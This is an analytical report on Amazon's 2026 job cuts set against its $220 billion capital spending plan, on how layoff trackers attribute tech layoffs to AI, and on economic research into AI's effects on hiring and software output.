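Amazon's October job cuts saved far too little to pay for its AI spending. Even the 30,000 earlier cuts save at most about a twentieth of what the company plans to spend on data centers and other long-term assets in 2026. But those earlier savings are large compared with the recent rise in the amount such assets take off Amazon's yearly profit. If Amazon is cutting jobs because of its AI spending, it is more likely doing so to protect profit than to raise cash.

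### What the $220 billion covers

Free Press Journal's *Amazon Cuts Nearly 1,000 Jobs In India, US, UK* (2026) mentioned a "$220 billion AI investment" alongside the October 7 cuts. Amazon gave that figure for its entire capital expenditure for the year. When it announced its original plan of about $200 billion in February, it described spending "across Amazon" and listed chips, robotics and satellites as well as AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy raised the figure to $220 billion on July 30 because of higher memory costs. The extra $20 billion therefore mostly covers higher prices rather than more data centers.

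Amazon has not said how much of the $220 billion is for AI. Jassy told investors in July that the majority of the original $200 billion would support "AI and AWS", according to VectorShift's transcript. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, also rents out ordinary computing and storage. Jassy argued that AI increases demand for those too, because AI agents do much of their work on ordinary processors. That makes AI spending hard to separate from the rest. AI's share is probably well over half, but it is not the whole amount.

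Amazon kept its plan to spend about $220 billion in 2026 when it reported third-quarter results on October 29, according to Herrera (2026) in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported that Amazon expected to spend significantly more in 2027. Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter, 43% more than in the second, which brought its total for the first nine months to about $172 billion. That leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter, so Amazon will exceed its plan unless spending falls sharply.

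### How wages and data centers reach the accounts

Amazon pays cash for both wages and servers right away. It deducts wages from that year's profit in full, but spreads the cost of servers over the years it expects to use them, as a yearly charge called depreciation. Jassy put the useful life of a server at five to six years or more, so $1 billion of servers would reduce profit by at most $200 million a year.

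Buildings cost even less per year, since Jassy expects a data center to earn money for more than 30 years. Amazon also starts paying for a data center about two years before it can install the servers, and depreciation begins only when an asset is ready for use, so much of the money Amazon spent in 2026 will not reduce its profit until 2027 or later.

### Where the cash comes from

Amazon (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that its operations generated $161.4 billion in cash in the twelve months to June 2026, after paying wages, suppliers and taxes. It spent $169.0 billion on property and equipment over the same period, net of property sales and incentives. Its free cash flow, the difference between the two, was minus $7.6 billion.

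In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the twelve months to September. Free cash flow fell to minus $42.4 billion, which the company attributed mainly to AI investment. A full year of spending at $220 billion would exceed that operating cash flow by about $52 billion.

Amazon has covered the gap mainly by borrowing. It raised $81.9 billion of long-term debt in the twelve months to June, and its total long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It borrowed much more than the data centers required, partly because it also spent $42 billion on acquisitions and stakes in other companies. At the end of June it held $123 billion in cash and securities. When an analyst asked in July how Amazon would fund the next two years, its chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, mentioned the debt and said the company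 had "a lot of options".

Amazon expects its cloud customers to repay the investment. Wallstreetcn reported that, at the end of September, these customers had signed contracts for $578 billion of services that AWS had yet to deliver. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has committed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS over ten years, according to Herrera. That averages $11 billion a year, about as much as the 30,000 job cuts save on a generous estimate. Some of this money may come from Amazon itself, which has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic.

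### What the cuts save

Amazon does not separate the pay of office staff from that of warehouse workers in its results, so the savings can only be estimated by assuming a cost per job. The table uses $250,000 to $400,000 a year, including benefits, payroll taxes and shares. That range is plausible for an engineer in Seattle but probably too high for many of the staff in India who lost their jobs on October 7.

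| | October rounds (at most 1,250 jobs) | Earlier cuts (30,000 jobs) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving | $0.31 billion to $0.5 billion | $7.5 billion to $12 billion |
| Share of the $220 billion plan | 0.14% to 0.23% | 3.4% to 5.5% |
| Days of capital expenditure it would cover | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12 to 20 |
| Increase in operating margin | 0.04 to 0.06 percentage points | 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points |

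No realistic assumption about pay would change the result for October. Even if each job cost $1 million a year, the two rounds would save 0.6% of the $220 billion plan. If only half of the plan were for AI, the October savings would still cover less than 0.5% of that half. Dismissing all 320,000 office workers would not cover the full plan either, since at $400,000 each they cost $128 billion a year.

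Amazon's interest expense was $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, $0.8 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025. The increase for those three months alone was larger than the amount the October rounds would save in a year.

The cash savings are smaller than those in the table because Amazon pays its staff partly in shares, which reduce profit but use no cash. Amazon recorded an expense of $19.3 billion for these shares in the twelve months to June. If nearly all of them went to about 350,000 office workers, the average was about $55,000 each. On that basis, the October rounds would save $0.24 billion to $0.43 billion a year in cash.

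Severance reduces the savings further in the first year. On the third-quarter call in 2025, Jassy estimated severance costs at $1.8 billion, according to Amazon. That is about $129,000 per job if it covered only the 14,000 cuts announced that October, or $60,000 if it also covered the 16,000 cuts of January 2026. At those rates, severance for 1,250 people would cost $75 million to $160 million.

The October rounds may therefore have cost Amazon more than they saved in 2026. Even if all 1,250 people had cost $400,000 a year and left the payroll on the day of the announcement, Amazon would have saved only about $110 million by the end of December. At $250,000 each, it would have saved about $70 million, less than the lower estimate of severance.

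### Pressure on profit

In October 2025 Jassy said that the first of the big cuts was "not really financially driven". The comparison with $220 billion seems to support him, but it understates how much the earlier cuts added to profit, because the savings recur every year and the $220 billion buys assets that Amazon will use for many years. It is fairer to compare the savings with depreciation.

Amazon's depreciation and amortization, the yearly charge for long-lived assets, rose by $16.6 billion to $75.2 billion in the twelve months to June. Savings from the 30,000 job cuts would offset 45% to 72% of that increase, and savings from the October rounds would offset 2% to 3%. The charge also covers warehouses, leases and video programmes, so AI did not cause all of the increase. Still, an executive trying to keep profit margins steady during the AI build-out would have had good reason to cut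 30,000 jobs.

Other lines in the second-quarter results fit this explanation. Sales rose 20% from a year earlier, but general and administrative costs fell 6%, or $0.18 billion, and share-based pay fell 8%. Spending on technology and infrastructure, which includes both data centers and engineers' pay, rose by $6.0 billion. But 30,000 cuts should save $1.9 billion to $3 billion a quarter, much more than the fall in general and administrative costs. Either the rest of the savings are in other lines, where pay rises, new hiring and growth offset them, or the assumption about pay is too high.

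Amazon's operating margin in the third quarter was 13.9%, the highest it has ever reported, so its profit margin was not under visible pressure in October. Managers could still feel pressure from the costs they expect next, since depreciation on the data centers now under construction has yet to begin. Investors were also nervous about how much cash Amazon was spending. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported that the shares fell 7% after the results, and Herrera noted that the forecast for fourth-quarter operating profit was below what analysts expected. Both October rounds of cuts came before the shares fell, though investors were already worried about the spending.

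Pressure of this kind could lead to many small cuts, none of which has a noticeable effect alone. The head of a retail or devices team can't control how many chips AWS buys, but can control how many people the team employs. If Amazon's finance department asked 40 such teams to cut 250 jobs each, the company would save $2.5 billion to $4 billion a year. Nobody has reported that it gave such an instruction. But on reporters' figures, Amazon's smaller rounds, which are the robotics cuts in March, the two October rounds and the December 1 round, total only roughly 2,300 jobs, worth $0.6 billion to $0.9 billion a year.

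Amazon may also have spent some of the savings on other employees. Free Press Journal cited a Business Insider report that Amazon's recruiters had approached former staff, including people it had laid off, about jobs in AI, machine learning and cloud computing. A spokeswoman said rehiring former employees was an established practice. If Amazon used savings from retail job cuts to hire AI engineers, it was reorganising around AI and had less of those savings left to spend on chips.

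### Microsoft's cuts

Microsoft also cut jobs while spending heavily on AI. On July 6, 2026, it announced that it would eliminate about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its workforce, in a year when it expected capital expenditure of about $190 billion. A few days earlier, Fortune (2026) had described the planned cuts as a way to control costs while AI took up more of the budget. According to Ellison, Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson went further, telling reporters that Microsoft was shrinking its workforce "in order to pay for its AI investments".

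Microsoft's own explanation was less direct. In *The latest in our company transformation*, Amy Coleman, the company's chief people officer, told employees that Microsoft was focusing "our people, investments, and energy" on its priorities. "Investments" could include data centers, but she did not name them in that explanation. She also said the jobs were "not being replaced by AI", which is compatible with Luria's account. The claim that Microsoft cut jobs to pay for AI therefore rests on inferences by reporters and analysts, much like the same claim about Amazon.

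The cuts may also have had other causes, including low profits at Microsoft's Xbox gaming business, which The Straits Times' *Microsoft AI layoffs* (2026) described. Microsoft's history also shows that layoffs do not always free money. It cut 15,000 jobs in two rounds in May and July 2025, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that July in *Recommitting to our why, what, and how* (2025) that overall headcount was "relatively unchanged". If Microsoft hired about as many people as it dismissed, it could not have saved much on payroll unless the new employees were paid less.

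At the pay assumed for Amazon, the 4,800 cuts would save Microsoft $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion a year, or 0.6% to 1% of its capital expenditure. A later buyout offer could save more. Collins (2026) reported on October 27, in *Microsoft offers 60,000 workers voluntary redundancy buyout option*, that 27% of employees could take a payment to leave. About a third of those who received a smaller offer in April accepted it. If the same share accepted this one, 20,000 people would leave and Microsoft would save $5 billion to $8 billion a year before the cost of the payments, which is less than 5% of its capital expenditure.

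## How the October total was counted

NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, reported in an end-of-month roundup that more than 5,000 technology jobs were cut in October 2026. Amazon, Netflix and eBay account for up to two-thirds of that total. The total is a fair rough guide to the job cuts technology companies announced that month, but it can't show how many people had left by October 31 or how many jobs AI had taken over.

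### What went into the 5,000

NDTV Profit combined company disclosures, media estimates and layoff-tracker entries, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes's account of the roundup covers Amazon, Netflix, eBay, the software firm HubSpot and TomTom, a Dutch maker of maps and navigation software. The figures vary widely in quality. Netflix told its staff roughly how many jobs it would cut. eBay's filing gave only a percentage, which Reuters converted into about 1,100 jobs. Both figures for Amazon are upper limits from unnamed people.

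Two days later, *October Tech Layoffs 2026* (Nayak, 2026) reported a more exact number from the tracker Layoffs.fyi, which had counted 5,191 technology jobs cut worldwide in October. NDTV Profit may well have taken much of its total from the same database, so the agreement between the two numbers is weak evidence that either is right.

The four rounds at Amazon, Netflix and eBay total at most about 3,350 jobs: 1,000 and 250 at Amazon, 1,000 at Netflix and 1,100 at eBay. Other employers must therefore account for at least 1,650 of the 5,000, or about 1,840 of the 5,191.

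The upper limits could affect the headline total. If Layoffs.fyi entered 1,000 for Amazon's Stores division but Amazon actually cut 400, the October total would be about 4,600.

Many of the people in the total were also still at work when the month ended. eBay and HubSpot, which account for about 1,760 of the 5,191 jobs, or a third, expect to complete most of their cuts in the first quarter of 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *HubSpot to cut 660 jobs as the company pivots to AI* that HubSpot's timetable depends partly on European laws that require employers to consult staff.

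### HubSpot, TomTom and the remaining jobs

HubSpot cut nearly 660 jobs, about 7% of its staff, the largest cut that EconoTimes describes outside Amazon, Netflix and eBay. Stan called the cuts an "AI restructuring", although HubSpot's chief executive had denied that efficiency gains from AI drove them. Readers who saw only the headline would probably assume that AI had replaced those workers.

TomTom announced on October 15 that it would reorganise around three divisions, affecting about 200 jobs. Its results release also cited opportunities for AI in automated driving and location intelligence. Those are areas where TomTom hopes to sell products, so citing them doesn't amount to blaming AI for the cuts.

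Counting HubSpot and TomTom leaves roughly 980 of the 5,191 jobs at other employers. Some of these may have been at the video-game publisher Electronic Arts, which *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) listed among the companies that cut staff in October.

HubSpot and TomTom both discussed AI around the time of their cuts, but neither said that AI had replaced anyone, and together their cuts made up only 17% of the October total. Nayak nevertheless blamed the month's cuts on restructuring and "aggressive shifts toward artificial intelligence". The Layoffs.fyi total can't support that claim because it doesn't show why the jobs were cut.

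### A quiet month for layoffs

October was a calm month by the standards of 2026, although Nayak called it "another turbulent month". Layoffs.fyi had counted more than 135,000 technology job cuts by the end of October, an average of about 13,500 a month, and October's total was less than 40% of that average. *One month into 2026, global tech and startup layoffs near 25,000* (Panda, 2026) reports that the same tracker counted 24,818 cuts at 27 companies in January. Amazon made 16,000 of those cuts, nearly two-thirds.

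Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 43,994 announced job cuts across all U.S. industries in October. That was the lowest October total since 2023, according to Bramwell's *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* (2026). The total for the first ten months was 617,189, down 44% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026).

In November the Challenger total rose 71% to 75,321, but technology was not the main reason. Blumenfeld reported 6,949 technology cuts that month, 44% fewer than in November 2025, while makers of consumer products announced 16,807.

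### Why the totals for 2026 disagree

Published totals for technology layoffs in 2026 range from about 94,000 to nearly 200,000. Gonzales reported a count of about 196,000 from the site TrueUp. In *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026), IANS reported a count of over 163,000 from the website TradingPlatforms.

| Counter | Technology jobs cut in 2026 | Period | Scope |
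|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase, in EconoTimes | At least 94,046 | January to August | United States |
| Layoffs.fyi, in Nayak | More than 135,000 | January to October | Worldwide |
| TradingPlatforms, in IANS | 163,427 | January to early August | Worldwide |
| Challenger, in Blumenfeld | 178,450 | January to November | Announced by employers based in the US |
| TrueUp, in Gonzales | 196,349 | January to October 23 | Technology companies, including their non-technical staff |

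The different end dates explain only a little of the gap between the counts. TradingPlatforms had already counted 28,000 more cuts by early August than Layoffs.fyi had by the end of October.

Subtracting November leaves Challenger with about 171,500 technology cuts through October, well above Layoffs.fyi's 135,000, even though Layoffs.fyi counts cuts worldwide and Challenger's coverage is narrower. The gap may be partly because Challenger counts announcements by US-based employers, and some of the jobs they cut are abroad. Trading Economics' *October US Job Cuts Reach 22-Year High* puts Challenger's technology total for January at 22,291, mostly from Amazon. Amazon could account for most of that total only if Challenger included all or nearly all of the company's 16,000 cuts, which were worldwide.

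Anyone counting layoffs also has to decide which jobs are technology jobs. TrueUp counts everyone who works at a technology company, including recruiters and lawyers as well as programmers. Gulf News' *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring* (2026) mentioned about 600 job cuts at an Amazon logistics facility in Florida. If warehouse jobs count as technology jobs because Amazon runs the warehouse, closing one building can add more to a total than Amazon's October 28 round did. Netflix could also be classed as an entertainment company and eBay as a retailer. Moving Amazon's January cuts from technology to retail would lower Challenger's technology total for the year by 9% and raise its retail total of 20,932 by 76%.

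A buyout offer becomes a job loss only if the employee accepts it. McIntyre (2026), in *Is Tech On It's Way To 500,000 Layoffs?*, began a count of jobs lost to AI with the 60,000 people to whom Microsoft had offered buyouts. Nayak cited early reports that about 3,000 had accepted, though more probably will.

Counts can differ widely even for a single employer. Business software maker Oracle made the largest technology cuts of the year. In April, Business Today (2026) put them at around 30,000. Gulf News later reported 25,754, and McIntyre reported 21,000 in October. Because the later figures are lower, further layoffs can't explain the difference. The gap of about 9,000 between the highest and lowest figures is larger than the October tally for the technology industry.

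A roundup that pools several kinds of source is particularly at risk of counting the same cuts twice. Suppose a company announces 1,000 cuts worldwide and then files a WARN notice for 400 of the same jobs in California. Adding the two figures gives 1,400 instead of 1,000. Double counting can also happen over several years, if a tracker records a company's long-term target for cuts and then records each round made to meet it.

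Forecasts based on such totals deserve even less trust. IANS wrote on October 29 that technology layoffs would probably exceed 300,000 in 2026. To reach that figure, TrueUp's count would have had to rise by more than 100,000 in the last ten weeks of the year. At its pace up to October 23, it would end the year at about 242,000.

### How Challenger counts AI

Challenger has recorded AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023, and the number of cuts employers attribute to it varies widely from month to month. In July 2026 employers blamed AI for 10,970 cuts, a third of the total, and it was the leading reason for the fifth month in a row, Blumenfeld reported. In November they blamed it for 20,992, more than 16 times the October figure, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The October figure was therefore about 1,300 at most.

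In October 2026, when Amazon, Netflix and eBay made their cuts, American employers named AI as the reason for no more than 3% of the job cuts they announced. In October 2025, they had named it as the reason for 31,039 job cuts, according to IndustryWeek's *Challenger Report* (2025).

The 88% fall in AI-attributed cuts between July and October, and the rebound in November, reflect which large employers happened to announce cuts and how they explained them, rather than changes in how useful AI tools were. The consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, which 中财网 linked to automation. Challenger counted 15,790 cuts that month in Ohio, where the company is based, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those jobs are Procter & Gamble's and Challenger filed them under AI, a single multi-year plan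 accounted for most of November's AI total. Inland News Today reported Andy Challenger as saying that consumer-goods makers and insurers, "not just technology companies", were now citing AI.

Netflix and eBay together cut about 2,000 jobs, more than Challenger attributed to AI in all of October, so it can't have filed both rounds under AI unless it counted only part of each. Amazon's two rounds would just fit within the AI total, but only if nearly every other cut attributed to AI nationwide that month was tiny. None of the three companies gave AI as its reason, so Challenger probably put none of their cuts in that category.

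中财网 reports 142,393 AI cuts from January to November, 160% more than in the same months of 2025 and 21% of all announced cuts. The share rose partly because other cuts fell. Employers announced about 1.17 million cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, and more than half of the drop since then came from government, where cuts fell by 92%. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI cuts would have been 12% of it, still well above the 2025 share of about 5%.

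### Broader AI labels

Programs.com, a guide to degree courses, counts AI-related layoffs more broadly than Challenger. It has counted 172,871 affected employees at 37 companies in 2026. *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025) draws on company disclosures, earnings calls and press reports in which AI or automation was "directly named as a driver". It covers all industries worldwide, so its total can exceed Layoffs.fyi's total for every kind of technology layoff. The list also counts multi-year targets in the year a company announces them. Citigroup's target of 20,000 job cuts made up nearly half of the list's total for 2024.

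Some entries don't meet the stated standard. For ASML, which makes machines for producing computer chips, Duarte mentions record orders from the AI boom and quotes the finance chief on cutting jobs "at a moment of strength", but neither is a statement that AI drove the cuts.

The Amazon entry is more important because it covers all 30,000 earlier cuts. In Duarte's summary, Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, gave advances in AI as one reason Amazon could operate with fewer people. But in her October 2025 message she mentioned AI only as something that speeds up innovation, and in her January message, which announced 16,000 of the cuts, she didn't mention it at all. Those 16,000 jobs are 9% of the list's total for 2026. The list's October 2 update came before all four October rounds, so its total includes none of them.

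TradingPlatforms used an even looser link to connect 17,094 of Amazon's cuts to AI. Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) supported the figure with chief executive Andy Jassy's prediction that generative AI would eventually shrink the office workforce, but Jassy had denied that AI was driving the cuts then under way. If the forecast alone were enough, any job Amazon cuts for years would count as tied to AI, whatever the reason, including those cut in October. TradingPlatforms' published figures date from the summer, however, and don't cover October.

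EconoTimes reported that companies or the press attributed 33% of the layoff events in the Layoffs.fyi tracker to AI in 2026, up from 1% in 2024. Roger Lee, who founded Layoffs.fyi, said that even the largest of these cases did not show that AI had taken over the dismissed employees' tasks. The 33% figure covers the whole year and doesn't show whether the Amazon, Netflix or eBay cuts were among those attributed to AI.

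Lee's 33% is a share of layoff events, while the TradingPlatforms figure in IANS's August report is a share of jobs, with 91,215 of 163,427 cuts, or 56%, tied to AI. The two measures can differ widely. If one layoff event of 10,000 jobs has an AI label and two of 1,000 jobs each do not, AI features in 33% of the events and 83% of the jobs. Large companies' layoffs also attract more press coverage, which gives reporters more chances to attach the label.

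### New York's question about automation

In March 2025, New York State added a box to its WARN form for employers to tick if technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoff. Employers who tick it must then specify the technology, such as AI or robots. In the first few months, employers filed hundreds of notices, and none of them ticked the box.

That early result is hard to reconcile with the thousands of cuts that employers elsewhere were blaming on AI, but the form's question is narrower. A company could truthfully leave the box empty if it cut jobs to pay for data centers or because it expected AI to take over the work next year. Employers may also be more willing to talk about AI to investors than to a state labor department. For the October rounds, a New York notice from Amazon or Netflix would be the closest thing to a formal statement on whether AI replaced workers,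 but it would cover only the jobs in that state.

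## What research says about AI as a cause of layoffs

Layoff trackers record what employers and reporters say about AI. Economists have looked for its effects more directly, in payroll records, labour surveys and software logs. By early December 2026 they had fairly good evidence that companies were hiring fewer young people for work AI can do, and much less evidence that AI was causing layoffs.

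None of these studies identifies the cause of a particular company's layoffs. They compare groups of thousands or millions of workers, while Amazon, Netflix and eBay laid off at most about 3,350 people in their four October rounds. The research can only show whether AI is a likely or an unusual explanation for cuts of this kind.

### The missing office jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market, and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attributed the gap to companies hiring fewer people, not to layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

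This estimate compares employment with a trend line, so it depends heavily on how steep the line is. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier put the gap at about 3 million jobs, or 8%. He assumed that employment would have kept growing by 1.9% a year, as it did from 2015 to 2019. If growth would have slowed to 1.3% a year anyway, his gap halves to about 1.5 million, though that may not be why the two estimates differ.

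The timing also suggests that AI did not start the decline, though it may have prolonged it. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the main white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies could not have made much use of it by then. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) listed companies correcting pandemic over-hiring and streamlining their operations as factors alongside automation.

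### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared occupations with each other, so they did not need a trend line. They used records from ADP, a payroll company, for firms they could follow every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

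Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed groups had at the start, they had about 89 at the end, compared with about 110 if they had grown as fast as the other groups. The study's headline figure of 19% is how far 89 falls below 110. About half of that gap is growth that didn't happen, so the figure does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs.

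Older workers did much better, with employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups growing by about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% in the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. These findings matter for the October cuts because most of the people Amazon, Netflix and eBay dismissed were presumably over 25.

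The study's main weakness is that exposed occupations differ from others in ways besides their exposure to AI. Critics have proposed several other explanations for the gap. Google economists, for example, blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The table shows the Stanford team's results when it adjusts for such differences. It covers firms the team could follow back to 2018 and compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

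| Adjustment | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All of these together | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, while education accounts for about half. With all three adjustments, the margin of error includes zero. But it isn't clear that adjusting for education is right. If AI is good at what people learn in college, graduates' jobs are exposed for that reason, and the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

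The role of remote work is more disputed than the table implies. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, they found that the link between AI and falling junior hiring largely disappears once they account for working from home. Perhaps managers are reluctant to hire beginners they would have to train over video calls. The Stanford team used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work and still found most of the gap. Neither study refutes the other, because they cover different countries and years, and one counts hires while the other counts people employed.

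### Weaker findings from Canada

Statistics Canada economists found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations, which include resignations and layoffs, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). They used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and grouped jobs by whether AI was likely to replace human tasks or help with them.

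The figures for people aged 15 to 29 conflict with the American result. In jobs with little exposure to AI, their hiring rate fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In the jobs where AI was most likely to replace people, it fell only from 3.2% to 3%. If AI were the main reason for weak youth hiring, the rate should have fallen more in the second group.

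Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell by about a quarter, from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, thought firms might simply have been correcting for over-hiring.

In the Canadian study, the effect of AI is hard to separate from other changes in the economy. Mehdi mentioned American tariffs and sharp changes in immigration. If tariffs hit factories hardest, they would cut hiring in jobs with little exposure to AI, which could hide an AI effect in more exposed jobs. The study's age group is also broad. It includes both teenagers in summer jobs and graduates looking for their first programming job, whereas the American gap is largest among people aged 22 to 25.

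### Why slower hiring is different from layoffs

Suppose 100 people leave an office of 1,000 every year and the company normally replaces them all. If AI lets 950 people do the same work, the company can hire 50 that year instead of 100. It has no layoffs to announce because it dismisses nobody, and layoff trackers don't count the 50 applicants who would otherwise have been hired.

The chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told staff to prove that AI could not do a job before they asked to hire someone for it. Under such a rule, AI could reduce a company's workforce for years without causing any layoffs.

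Most studies that measure AI's effects on hiring and departures separately find that hiring has changed more. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied France for the country's central bank in *Generative AI*, and the Bank of Canada examined unemployment risk by occupation.

| Study | Hiring in exposed jobs | Departures from exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, United States | Fell more for young workers than in less exposed jobs | Fell at least as much for young workers as in the least exposed jobs |
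| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | Permanent hires of young people fell more than in other jobs | Contract terminations fell |
| Bank of Canada | Unemployed people found work less easily | Stayed about equal to those in less exposed jobs |
| Statistics Canada | No broad evidence of a substantial fall caused by AI | No broad evidence of a substantial rise caused by AI |

A general shortage of job openings also hurts young people most, whether or not AI is involved. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in their unemployment to weak hiring rather than lost jobs.

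Departures are an imperfect guide to layoffs because they usually include resignations. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 employees leave each month, of whom 15 resign and 5 are laid off. Later the job market worsens, so only 9 resign, while employers lay off 7. Total departures have fallen by a fifth, but layoffs have risen by 40%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and others that finds suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated Californians in exposed jobs. Amazon, Netflix and eBay all have many such employees, so this may be the most relevant finding, but it is tentative and covers only one state.

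Low resignation rates can also lead to layoffs, because a company that wants to shrink has to either wait for people to leave or dismiss them. If 3% of Netflix's 16,000 employees resigned each year (a hypothetical rate), the company would need about two years to lose 1,000 people without layoffs. At 10%, it would need less than eight months. A company faces the same choice whether it wants to shrink because of AI or because its revenue is growing more slowly than planned.

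Judging by the employment research, AI is less likely to be the main cause of a layoff than most headlines suggest, but it may still influence how many people a company thinks it needs.

### More code from each engineer

Software engineers were among those who lost jobs at Amazon and Netflix in October, and researchers have measured AI's effect on programming in more detail than its effect on most other office work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are batches of code changes that a programmer submits for checking. By April 2026, the number of pull requests per developer had risen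 to 2.09 times its earlier level.

Not all of that increase is clearly due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. To estimate what would have happened anyway, they used developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. They estimated that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came for all developers at once in early 2026, so they couldn't tell from the data whether better AI tools caused it. Developers also chose when to start using AI, and conditions for using it were unusually good at the company, which set no limit on spending on AI tools.

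The extra code left each reviewer with about twice as many pull requests to check, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though some faults take longer to appear.

The same company seems to have had more developers at the end. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number per developer roughly doubled, which implies that nearly 50% more people were submitting code. Some of them were managers who had gone back to programming. Even so, the company did not halve its engineering staff when each engineer's output doubled.

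In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether AI coding tools lead to more finished software and more use of it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of code changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install. More new apps appeared in the large app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

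Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that still depend on people. For example, suppose a release takes 100 hours: 35 for writing code and 65 for deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, those 35 hours fall to 12.5 and the whole release takes 77.5, so the same team can produce 29% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the team could produce only 54% more.

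Their study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which is a serious gap here. Engineers at Amazon, Netflix and eBay mostly work on websites and internal systems that change continually, so counting releases may not measure their work. The age of the code may matter too. He and colleagues found a 44% gain in projects begun since 2022 but only a 12% gain in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. All three companies date from the 1990s and have plenty of old code.

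The number of engineers a company needs depends both on how much each one produces and on how much more software the company wants when software gets cheaper, so even a reliable figure for output would not settle it. Suppose each engineer produces 1.3 times as much and the cost of software falls in proportion. The number of engineers the company needs is multiplied by 1.3 to the power of (*e* − 1), where *e* is the elasticity of demand, or roughly the percentage increase in the amount of software a company wants when the cost of software falls by 1%. If *e* is 0.5, the company needs 12% fewer engineers. If *e* is 1, it needs the same number, and if *e* is 1.5, it needs 14% more. Neither study measured *e*, which could easily differ between Amazon's Kindle team and its cloud business.

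More code could also change which engineers a company wants. When review becomes the bottleneck, people who can judge code are more valuable than people who mainly write it. That would fit the weak demand for beginners in the ADP data. AI could then also lead a company to dismiss some programmers and hire others in the same month, with little change in the total.

### The case for AI washing

People who think companies exaggerate AI's role can point to a mismatch between layoff announcements and the employment studies. American employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement.

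The studies are poor evidence that employers are lying when they attribute job cuts to AI. Levanon's estimate implies that the white-collar sectors employ about 34.5 million people, and the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI are 0.4% of that. Even if AI caused all of those cuts, the loss would be hard to see in broad employment figures. The studies do contradict the claim that AI is already eliminating office jobs on a large scale.

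There is better evidence of a motive. Most of the US hiring managers in the survey described earlier admitted to emphasising AI when they explain cuts. Their answer is fairly credible because people seldom volunteer something so unflattering. But the cause they emphasised may still have been real. A manager who cut 20 jobs, 5 of them because of a chatbot, and then talked only about the chatbot would count among those who admitted it.

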